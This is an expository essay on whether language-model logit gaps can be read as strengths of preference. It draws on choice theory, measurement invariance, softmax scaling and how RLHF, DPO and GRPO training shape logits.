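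In a probit model with correlated noise, the distance d(x, y) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' noise terms. The traveller may be unsure how much she would enjoy Paris this year, but that uncertainty affects both Paris trips equally, so it cancels when she compares them. When she compares Paris with Rome, her separate uncertainties about the two cities remain.

Experiments show that people can choose more reliably between one pair of options than another even when the difference is the same size in both pairs. In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal to each other in area. The inmates correctly picked the larger one 85% of the time (log-odds of 1.7) against the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of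 the time (log-odds of 0.7) against the one with a more different shape. This case is particularly clear because the experimenters knew that the true difference in area was the same in both comparisons.

The same thing happens with money. He and Natenzon report a 2012 study by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer, who recorded thousands of choices among simple lotteries by 21 Caltech students. For each student, they found a high-risk and a low-risk lottery that the student chose about equally often. They then added a lottery better than the low-risk one in every respect. Students chose the added lottery over the low-risk one 95% of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78% of the time.

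The moderate utility model can accommodate all these results, but its main weakness is that it can also accommodate many other patterns of choice. He and Natenzon prove that it fits a set of choices between pairs exactly when the choices are moderately transitive. Roughly, if x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z more than 60% of the time. A Fechnerian model would require at least 80%. In the proof, He and Natenzon give the options whole-number utilities (1, 2, 3 and so on) in order of rank and use the distances between options to account for everything else. Any moderately transitive choices from a finite set are therefore consistent with equal steps in value between neighbouring ranks.

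The model's logits of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C could come from values of 3, 2 and 1 if the distance is 1 between A and B, 1/2 between B and C, and 2/3 between A and C. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and dividing the differences in value by them gives 1, 2 and 3, the original logit gaps. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, so the larger gap between B and C might mean that the model values B over C twice as much as A over B, or only that B and C are easier to compare.

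A language model reads both options before it computes their logits, so the logits could already reflect the effect of similarity, even if the model's noise comes from sampling software that adds the same kind of noise to every token. Buchanan and Foster exclude this possibility by assuming that the scale factor κ is constant. If κ could vary from pair to pair, a gap of 5 for the dollar and 0.5 for the cities would be compatible with the values in the table.

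### Preferences that change from day to day

In all these models the chooser has one set of values, and chance affects her choices. She might instead always choose what she prefers, but prefer different things on different days. For example, one man might badly want coffee on 70% of mornings and badly want tea on the rest. His neighbour might slightly prefer coffee every morning but be half asleep and pick up the wrong tin 30% of the time. Both drink coffee on 70% of mornings, but for the first man that figure measures how often he prefers coffee, not how strongly.

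Economists use a probability distribution over complete rankings to describe someone whose choices vary. The probability of choosing x over y, P(x, y), is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. In studies of a population's demand, economists often interpret P(x, y) as the share of consumers who prefer x to y. A 70% share doesn't show how strongly any of those consumers prefers x.

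He and Natenzon give an example based on Condorcet's paradox of voting. A person holds each of three rankings a third of the time: x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y. She therefore chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each, and the log-odds of each choice are about 0.69. If these log-odds were differences in value, they would sum to zero around the cycle, but they sum to about 2.1. She has a definite ranking at any given time, but her choice frequencies don't rank the three options because they form a cycle.

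Most cases are harder to classify, because the two accounts can predict the same behaviour. Luce's rule, for example, is both a Fechnerian model and a random utility model with Gumbel noise. The noise can represent mistakes or real changes in what the person values from one occasion to the next, and we can't tell which from the choice frequencies alone. The same question arises when language models reason before answering. A model with a logit gap of +4 in half its runs and −4 in the other half resembles the man whose tastes change from morning to morning.

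Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice frequencies do not reveal strength of preference on either account. They argue that theorists developed these models for people who lack a stable ranking or make errors in acting on one, and that it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of the differences between their preferences. This seems too strong in general. The neighbour with the wrong tin has a stable preference, and it isn't strange to suppose that it also has a strength. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the axioms are only about probabilities, so reading a utility difference as a strength of preference requires a further assumption, just as it does with lotteries.

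### What the defenders claim

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, openly assume that the more strongly someone prefers one option to another, the more likely she is to choose it. They allow any strictly increasing function from strength to probability, not just the logistic and normal ones, which they regard as conveniences with little basis in psychology. They also don't require strength to be a difference between two utilities. They keep only the order, so a stronger preference goes with a higher probability of choice, and vice versa.

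The leading example shows how much the usual link functions contribute to an estimate. The prizes are a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and $25 for sure. One buyer seeks risk and another avoids it, but under a standard formula for utility, their preferences among these prizes come in the same order of strength. A researcher who assumes only that stronger preferences make choices more reliable can't use the buyers' choice probabilities to tell them apart. Fitting a probit model to enough data would give a narrow range for a buyer's attitude to risk, but that precision would come largely from the assumed shape of the link function F.

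For logits, this defence would support saying that a gap of 3 shows a stronger preference than a gap of 1, but not that the preference is three times as strong. Even the weaker claim depends on what "strength" means. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter count moderate utility models as satisfying their premise, with the ratio in those models as the strength, so the traveller's preference for the dollar would again count as stronger than her preference between cities. They also count a model in which people make errors at one fixed rate whatever the stakes, by giving every preference the same strength. The premise holds in these cases because it is flexible about what strength is, so it can't show that choosing something more reliably means wanting it more in the ordinary sense.

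Human evidence supports the ordinary sense too. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter cite work by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani for their premise, and psychologists have long found that people choose faster and more consistently when one option is clearly better. Sequential-sampling models explain both patterns. In these models, a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until they favour one by a set margin. When the difference in value is large, she usually chooses the better option quickly. When it is small, she takes longer and makes more mistakes. This supports reading reliability as strength for options of a similar kind, where the distances between them are roughly equal. It doesn't extend to comparing a dollar with a choice of city. Response time also can't provide a second check on a language model that answers in a single pass, because the amount of computation doesn't depend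 on how close the options are.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution, because it shows that a person can choose an option reliably without being confident that it will turn out better. In one example, a person learns that one option is worth 1 for certain, while the other has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. She always chooses the second option because its expected value is 2, though she is only 2% confident that it will turn out better. The paper also shows that, under a logit rule, less noise leads to more reliable choices, more confidence and better outcomes. But that finding compares different amounts of noise in one choice problem, so it doesn't justify comparing different problems, such as the dollar and the cities.

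Chambers and colleagues also consider a more direct measure, the compensation a person would accept to switch to the option she didn't choose. A researcher could add money to the traveller's Rome trip until she chose it half the time. If every dollar is worth 0.01 to her, that takes $200, and the same method gives $1 for the Paris trips. The distance between the options doesn't affect these amounts, because she chooses each option half the time when the ratio is zero, and the ratio is zero exactly when the difference in value is zero. A researcher could do the same with a language model by raising the sum until the logit gap disappears. If the traveller's tastes really change from day to day, however, $200 is only the amount that gets her to choose Rome on half of the days.

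## Which changes to the numbers leave every choice the same?

If every logit in a model doubled, the gap between two options would also double, but a researcher would still have to add the same amount of money to the lower-scoring option to close it. Anyone who reads gaps as strengths of preference therefore has to know which features of logits belong to the model and which depend on how someone chose to write the numbers down.

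### When a statement about numbers is meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes (1963) point out in *Basic Measurement Theory* that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a unit, while the claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen needs none. The ratio of two temperatures, however, depends on the scale. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, today's is 1.10 times as high. In Celsius, the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Only ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales.

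Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. A change is admissible if the new numbers represent the same observations in the same way. For example, weights can be multiplied by any positive number, and temperatures can also have a constant added. Suppes and Zinnes remark that if the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius were not arbitrary, some weather experiment could show which was right. The corresponding experiment for logits is to change them and see whether the model ever answers differently.

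### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same number c to every logit for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both each exponential in softmax and their sum by e^c, which cancels when softmax divides one by the other. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 103, 102 and 100. According to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), practical softmax code uses this property by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them, so that no exponential exceeds 1.

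*AutoTool* (2025) includes a short proof of the converse, that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by a constant. So at a known temperature, the probabilities determine the gap between any two logits, but not their overall level.

Ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits either. The standard training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged. Some developers add a penalty called z-loss, which does change with the shift, to keep training numerically stable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training the open language model OLMo 2, gives the penalty as 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the total that softmax divides by. If 3, 2 and 0 were the only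 logits, the penalty would be about 0.001, and adding 10 to each would raise it to about 0.018. The penalty is zero when Z is 1, and each logit then equals the log-probability of its token. Even then, a single logit shows how likely the token is, not how much the model values the option.

So if label A has a logit of 12 in one prompt and 9 in another, the model doesn't necessarily value A more in the first. Log-probabilities don't have this problem, but they depend on the other options. A's log-probability is about −0.7 when it is one of two equally attractive options and about −1.4 when it is one of four, although A itself may be no less attractive.

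Some models pass their scores through a curve before softmax to stop them from growing too large. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every score before such a curve can alter the predictions. With a typical curve (30 times the hyperbolic tangent of the score divided by 30), scores of 3 and 2 come out 0.99 apart, but adding 20 to both first leaves them only 0.60 apart. A researcher should therefore record the numbers that enter softmax, after the curve has been applied.

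### Changing the unit

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that its last layer produces logits twice as large, and raises the temperature from 1 to 2. If the logits for A, B and C were 3, 2 and 0, they become 6, 4 and 0. The sampling software divides them by 2 and gets 3, 2 and 0 again. The probabilities stay the same for every prompt, so no experiment on the model's answers could detect the edit. Yet the gap between the logits for A and B has grown from 1 to 2. The size of the gap therefore has no clear meaning until someone states the temperature, which sets the unit.

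In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) proves the same thing for any chooser who follows a softmax rule. The rule multiplies differences in utility by a "sensitivity", which sets how sharply choices respond to them. Multiplying all the utilities by some number has the same effect on choices as multiplying the sensitivity by that number, so a change to one can always be cancelled by a change to the other. Economists who fit logit models to human choices therefore cannot estimate the two separately, and they usually set the scale to 1. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, do this too, but warn that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

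In Buchanan and Foster's equations, the scale factor κ and the temperature τ affect choices only through the ratio κ/τ. If a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a researcher who counts sampled answers can estimate this ratio but not κ or τ separately.

### Always taking the top answer

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so logits of 3, 2 and 0 lead to the same answer as logits of 3, 2.9 and −50. A researcher who gives the model a separate prompt for each pair of options can recover a full ranking but nothing more, because any change that preserves the order of the logits, such as cubing each one, leaves all those answers the same.

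Someone who sees only such a model's outputs is in the same position as the ordinalists, because choices reveal "only rankings" (NYU Stern's lecture slides, *Multinomial Choice Models*). Anyone with the model's weights can also see the gaps between the logits. But under greedy decoding the size of a gap has no effect on what the model does, so an observer can't confirm from its behaviour that the size means anything.

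### Differences or ratios?

At any temperature above zero, adding the same number to every logit or changing their unit doesn't change the ratio of one gap between logits to another. Another way of rewriting the numbers keeps every probability but changes those ratios.

Take four options, D, C, B and A, with logits u of 0, 1, 3 and 3.5. Now describe the same model with the numbers v = exp(u), which are 1, 2.7, 20.1 and 33.1. At temperature 1, the probability of choosing A when the only alternative is B is

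P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

Both formulas give 0.62, and they agree for every other pair. In u, the step from D to C (1) is twice as large as the step from B to A (0.5). In v, the step from B to A (13.0) is more than seven times as large as the step from D to C (1.7). Two people who read these differences as strengths of preference, one using u and the other using v, would disagree about which preference is stronger, and no choice among these options could settle the dispute.

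Suppes and Zinnes describe six formulas that reproduce any set of pairwise choice probabilities that follow Luce's rule. The two above are among them. Another is

P(A, B) = (w(A) + k) / (w(A) + w(B) + 2k)

where k is a positive constant that one may choose freely. The numbers w are unique up to positive affine transformation, and so are logits when the temperature is unknown. Both scales are therefore cardinal in the economists' sense. But differences in w are proportional to differences in v, so the two cardinal scales disagree about which step is larger. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that no one scale is the only correct one, and that the choice between them can rest "only on considerations of computational convenience". They do ask for strong psychological arguments before anyone adds a parameter that the mathematics doesn't need. This counts against w, which comes with an extra k, but not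 against v.

In Helzner's account of softmax, Luce's axiom yields only the positive weights. The preference for u comes from a further assumption that each weight is the exponential of the option's value.

A defender of u might appeal to temperature. If the software samples at temperature 10, the weights become exp(u/10), or 1, 1.11, 1.35 and 1.42. The step from D to C is now larger than the step from B to A (0.11 against 0.07), so the order of the steps has reversed because of a setting outside the model. Ratios of gaps in u are the same at every temperature. This seems a good reason to prefer u, but a defender of v can keep v fixed and treat the temperature as an exponent:

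P(A) / P(B) = (v(A) / v(B))^(1/τ)

One of Suppes and Zinnes's six formulas is of this kind, with a free exponent. It predicts the same choices as softmax at every temperature, and the differences in v stay the same.

Lotteries or exchanges could help to decide between u and v. If u is the model's lottery-based utility, the model should be indifferent between C for sure and a lottery that gives B with probability 1/3 and D otherwise. If v is, the probability of B in that lottery should be 9%. For an exchange, suppose the model's user owns a D and a B, and the model may replace the D with a C or the B with an A. The model should prefer to replace the D if its strengths of preference follow u, and the B if they follow v.

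### Rescaling inside the network

Some of a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, can also be rescaled without changing its choices. This matters to anyone looking for strength of preference there. A simple kind of hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose such a unit has an activation of 2 when the prompt mentions coffee and 1 when it mentions tea, and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 1.5. The unit then contributes 3 for coffee and 1.5 for tea. If we multiply all the unit's incoming weights (and its constant term, if it has one) by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the activations become 20 and 10, the outgoing weight becomes 0.15, and the contributions are still 3 and 1.5.

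Most current language models use smoother units, for which this trick fails, but they contain other pairs of weights that can be rescaled in the same way. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. In these layers, one set of weights prepares the information and a second set converts it for later use. Multiplying the first set by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes nothing computed afterwards.

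These changes leave every logit the same, so they are not an objection to reading logit gaps. But they make it unsafe to compare the activations of different units. The unit in the example responds twice as strongly to coffee as to tea both before and after the change, so that ratio is meaningful. But if a second unit has an activation of 4 when the prompt mentions coffee, it is more active than the first unit before the change and less active after it, even though the network computes the same thing.

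### Are log-odds really arbitrary?

Someone who reads gaps as strengths of preference could reply that the argument about units makes log-odds sound more arbitrary than they are. Anyone who samples from the model at temperature 1 will find the same log-odds, apart from sampling error. There is also a reason to choose temperature 1, since the standard training loss applies softmax to the logits without dividing them by anything. Dzhafarov makes a general point that supports this reply in *Empirical meaningfulness, measurement-dependent constants, dimensional analysis*. An unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can always pass it once it spells out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. For example, "Stendhal weighed 150" passes once "pounds" is added. Similarly, "the gap is 1.5" passes when restated as "the log-odds are 1.5 at temperature 1".

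The reply is correct about log-odds, but it doesn't turn them into differences in value. On Buchanan and Foster's assumptions,

log-odds of A over B = (κ/τ) × (V(A) − V(B))

If the log-odds are 1.5 at temperature 1, the difference in value could be 1 with a κ of 1.5, or 3 with a κ of 0.5. From the temperature, we know how much noise the software adds in logit units, but not how many logits correspond to one unit of value. We can therefore use the log-odds to work out the difference in value relative to the noise, but not its absolute size. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this for a single prompt with two options, where κ is "not separately identified from the strength of preference".

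Helzner sets the unit of value by convention, giving the worst consequence in a study a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so that sensitivity has a definite value. But this scale doesn't measure how much the difference between worst and best matters. A free coffee and a paid-off mortgage both get a 1 if each is the best consequence in its study. Helzner therefore compares sensitivities only within one design, where the consequences stay the same. The same difficulty arises for anyone who puts different people's interests on a common scale from 0 to 1.

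### What survives

The four options with logits of 0, 1, 3 and 3.5 show how each change affects the gaps:

| Change | New numbers for D, C, B, A | C minus D | A minus B | Ratio of the two gaps | Choices stay the same if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3, 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | – |
| Add 10 | 10, 11, 13, 13.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | (always) |
| Double | 0, 2, 6, 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | the temperature doubles too |
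| Square | 0, 1, 9, 12.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.31 | decoding is greedy |
| Take exp(u) | 1, 2.7, 20.1, 33.1 | 1.7 | 13.0 | 0.13 | odds are ratios of the new numbers |

The sign of every gap survives all these changes. The ratio of two gaps survives a shift or a change of unit, but surviving the last row requires the difference form, the assumption that values enter the odds through their differences. If u = κV + ζ, then

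(u(C) − u(D)) / (u(A) − u(B)) = (V(C) − V(D)) / (V(A) − V(B))

because ζ cancels within each gap and κ cancels between them. When the two gaps come from different prompts, each gap still loses its own ζ, but κ cancels only if it is the same in both. This is why the argument covers ratios within one model and one prompt format, and not ratios in general.

Suppes and Zinnes allow that their test may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Ratios of logit gaps between continuations of "So long and thanks for" also stay the same under every shift and change of unit, but they have nothing to do with what the model prefers.

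Where gaps do reflect value, their ratios give exchange rates. Suppose a model has a logit gap of zero between two hotels. Adding a $10 voucher to the first hotel creates a gap of 0.2, and adding free breakfast instead creates a gap of 1.0. If the difference form holds and every dollar counts equally, breakfast is worth $50. Doubling all the logits changes the gaps to 0.4 and 2.0, and breakfast is still worth $50. If v measured value instead, the original gaps would mean that the voucher raised the first hotel's value by 22% and breakfast raised it by 172%, which would make breakfast worth about $78.

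A researcher can avoid this disagreement by offering the model a choice between the hotel with breakfast and the same hotel with a voucher, then raising the voucher's value until the gap is zero. A gap that is zero in u is also zero in v, so this method needs only the signs of the gaps. It also doesn't assume that every dollar counts equally.

Buchanan and Foster's estimates for two small open-weight models show that models can have very different logit gaps but nearly the same exchange rate between return and risk. They write the value of a portfolio as V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent and R is the average squared return, which rises with risk. They estimate β as a ratio of two slopes, so multiplying all the logits by any positive number leaves it unchanged. This let them train the same preference into a model at three different logit scales. The estimates are a κ of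 0.249 and a β of 0.008 for Google's Gemma 2 (9B), and 0.039 and 0.009 for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B). For a choice between a portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation and one with 5% and 10%, they imply a gap in favour of the first of about 0.9 logits for Gemma 2 and about 0.13 for Llama 3.1. Read as strengths of preference, these gaps would make Gemma 2's preference about seven times as strong. But the extra expected return that offsets a rise of 100 in R is about 0.8 percentage points for Gemma 2 and about 0.9 for Llama 3.1.

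## Does training write strengths of preference into the logits?

Buchanan and Foster estimate that one unit of value corresponds to about six times as many logits in Gemma 2 as in Llama 3.1. Training produces both the sign and the size of every logit gap, so we can ask what the size depends on at each stage of training.

### Pretraining fits what people write

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. For Llama 3, the collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training reduces the average loss.

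Suppose "coffee" follows a certain phrase 75% of the time and "tea" follows it the other 25%. A model's average loss is 0.56 if it gives "coffee" a probability of 0.75, 0.65 if it gives 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. The loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies, which makes the logit gap between the two words log(75/25), or about 1.1.

After pretraining, a logit gap shows how much more often people write one thing than another in similar contexts. This is somewhat related to preference, because people write about what they like and choose. But if three times as many people write that they ordered coffee as tea, the gap is 1.1 whether they would have paid one cent more for coffee or five dollars more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about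 the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers written by experts. The loss is the same as before, so a gap between two logits now also reflects how often the experts would give one answer rather than the other.

### What reward training adds

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a number, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. Since the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike the ones it learned from, the developer also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, training maximises

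average of r(y) − λ × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. Both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, weighted by the KL coefficient λ.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same number m for every answer:

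r(y) − λ(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = m

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to one. Z cancels when we compare two answers. The result, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state in the same form, is

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/λ

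The trained log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the reward difference divided by λ. Suppose the starting model has a gap of −2, so that it favours B, and A's reward is higher by 1:

| λ | Starting gap | Added by the reward | Trained gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 10 | 8 | 0.9997 |

With the same reward difference, the model can favour B, favour neither answer or be almost certain to choose A, depending on λ, which the developer sets. GX-Chen and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 adds 100 to the logit gap and multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by more than 10⁴³.

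Reward differences therefore affect the gaps between logits, but so does the starting model. This is a problem for Buchanan and Foster's equation u = κV + ζ, in which ζ must be the same for every answer to a prompt. If reward is value, κ is 1/λ, but the starting log-probability takes the place of ζ and varies between answers. Suppose λ is 1 and the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1.5 and 0. If their starting logits are 0, 0.5 and 0, their trained logits are 3, 2 and 0. The rewards are evenly spaced, but the logit gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B because B started with a slightly higher logit.

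This distortion matters less when λ is smaller. At λ = 0.1, the logits in the example become 30, 15.5 and 0, and the two gaps are nearly equal. But no value of λ helps when two answers have the same reward. This often happens in mathematics, where every correct answer may get a 1 and every incorrect one a 0. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the odds between two correct answers then stay as they were in the starting model.

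Actual training can depart from the formula. Without a KL penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. No finite logit gap can achieve this, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes models' tendency to settle on a few answers, and that a KL penalty merely opposes that tendency.

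Some methods also alter the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the resulting policy differs fundamentally from the exponential formula. In a group of two answers, rewards of 1 and 0 become the same two numbers as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, so GRPO discards the size of the difference before the language model can learn it.

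### A separate constant for each prompt

Someone who has both the starting model and the trained model can run the formula backwards:

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

In the example above, the gap rose from −2 to 0 at λ = 0.5, which implies a reward difference of 0.5 × 2 = 1. At λ = 0.1 it rose from −2 to 8, which implies the same reward difference, 0.1 × 10 = 1. So we can calculate the reward difference from the change in the gap if we know λ, but not from the trained gap alone.

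The last term, λ log Z, is harder to find because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same trained model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a medical question doesn't change the trained model. Comparing the two models can therefore show that one answer has 1 unit more reward than another answer to the same prompt, but not that it has more reward than an answer to a different prompt.

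Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of this. Like most RLHF, it assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options with rewards in the place of utilities. Only the difference between two rewards matters in this rule, so when we substitute the backwards formula for each reward, λ log Z cancels. If A is the answer that a person preferred, the loss for that comparison is

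−log σ(λ × (trained gap − starting gap))

where σ is the logistic function and each gap is the log-odds of A over B. A developer can train the language model on people's comparisons with this loss, without building a reward model or using reinforcement learning. The rewards are implicit in how far the trained probabilities have moved.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse than the scores of a separate reward model, especially to unfamiliar kinds of data. They found this even when both were trained from the same language model with the same comparisons and loss function.

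The other weakness is that the difference between two models' log-probabilities can be very large for junk tokens that neither would ever produce. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, treated this difference between a Gemma model and a Llama model as an implicit reward. To correct for junk tokens, they multiplied each difference by the token's average probability in the two models. With this weighting, on a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama, and "Love" ranked second for Gemma, behind a formatting mark.

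### What the reward measures

Even if the logits recorded rewards perfectly, a reward difference might not measure strength of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference equals the log-odds that raters choose one answer over the other, so it reflects how much raters agree as well as how strongly each of them feels.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry rewards give the two improvements equal weight.

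They add that most datasets compare each pair of answers only once, so there is no observed frequency from which to calculate a difference. The reward model has to infer the size of the difference from comparisons of other answers. Richer rankings would help only partly. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains models on raters' choice of the best answer, or the best few, from a larger set, and gets better results than several pairwise methods. But a rater who puts an answer first among five still doesn't say how much better it is than the second.

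The reward also depends on which language model the developer used to build the reward model. In tests of ten reward models, Christian and colleagues found that those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pretrained models' probabilities differed in the same way.

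Training reward models from both families on identical comparisons narrowed the difference, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a similar difference remained between reward models built on Qwen, a third family, and those built on the other two. Pretraining can thus affect the gap between logits after training in two ways, through the starting probabilities and through the reward.

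### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available model if its only data are judgments about which of two answers is better. Two developers might agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which of two prompts matters more. If they must choose between a model that does better on the first prompt and one that does better on the second, the best choice differs for each developer. Their judgments about the answers are identical, so a method that uses only those judgments must give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

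The proof would still work if the developers also agreed about every lottery over answers to a single prompt. The data lack a common scale for improvements on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that a suitable reward function may have a different constant for each prompt but must have the same multiplier for all of them. The unknown constant in DPO is therefore harmless for this purpose, but a scale factor κ that varied from prompt to prompt would be a problem.

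Bradley–Terry rewards get their common scale by combining verdicts with the assumption that noise has the same size in every comparison. The theorem doesn't rule out this assumption, but the spelling error and the medical error make it hard to believe.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers for their willingness to pay. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, the labelers stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one or, for some pairs, compared the improvement with a reference improvement. In one pair, a labeler valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 more than the reply "#NAME?". In another, a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a chatty one.

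The dollar amounts were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar matters equally in every comparison. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts, which puts the labelers on a common scale by convention. They report "congruence" of about 67% between labelers on a small set of shared examples.

They then replaced the DPO loss with

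(λ × (trained gap − starting gap) − w)²

where w is the stated willingness to pay. This loss is zero when the trained gap equals the starting gap plus w/λ, so an improvement that is worth twice as much to the labeler should move the gap twice as far. Here training does aim to write strength of preference into the log-odds, although the strength is the labeler's and appears in the change from the starting gap.

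| Test | Ordinary DPO | With willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that labelers preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favoured the better answer in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

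The first row comes from 401 small tests in which two models differed on just three prompts, so labelers could judge each model as a whole. The other rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real data. The new loss hardly changed how often the model favoured the better answer, but it did better where the labelers cared more and worse on matters of style. This is expected if the amounts carry information about importance. The evidence is modest, because the differences in the later rows are mostly small and Whitfill and Slocum report a significance test only for the first row.

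They also found that a model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on verdicts. The first model had an advantage, since it had learned from amounts of the same kind. But the result shows that the amounts follow a pattern the model could learn, and that verdicts alone conveyed less of it.

### Do the logits already contain a reward function?

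Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that developers may not need human comparisons, because any model trained to predict text already contains a usable reward function. They call it the endogenous reward.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from someone's behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. They suppose that writers choose each token with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the value of the token, including the value of everything it leads to, and α sets how random the choices are. Finding the Q that best fits a body of text is then the same mathematical problem as training a model to predict the next token, so the logits are a solution. To get the reward for a single token, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the position that follows it:

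r(token) = Q(token) − α log Σ exp(Q(next token)/α)

When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

r(answer) = α log π(answer) + a constant for the prompt

When α = 1, the difference in endogenous reward between two answers is their log-odds. Li and colleagues note that an answer gets a higher reward if it occurs often in the training data.

Whether this number can be called a "reward" depends on what we assume about the writers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the proof assumes the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. Under that assumption, a popular misconception gets a high reward because many people repeat it. The proof also needs α to be the same in every context, which amounts to assuming a constant κ.

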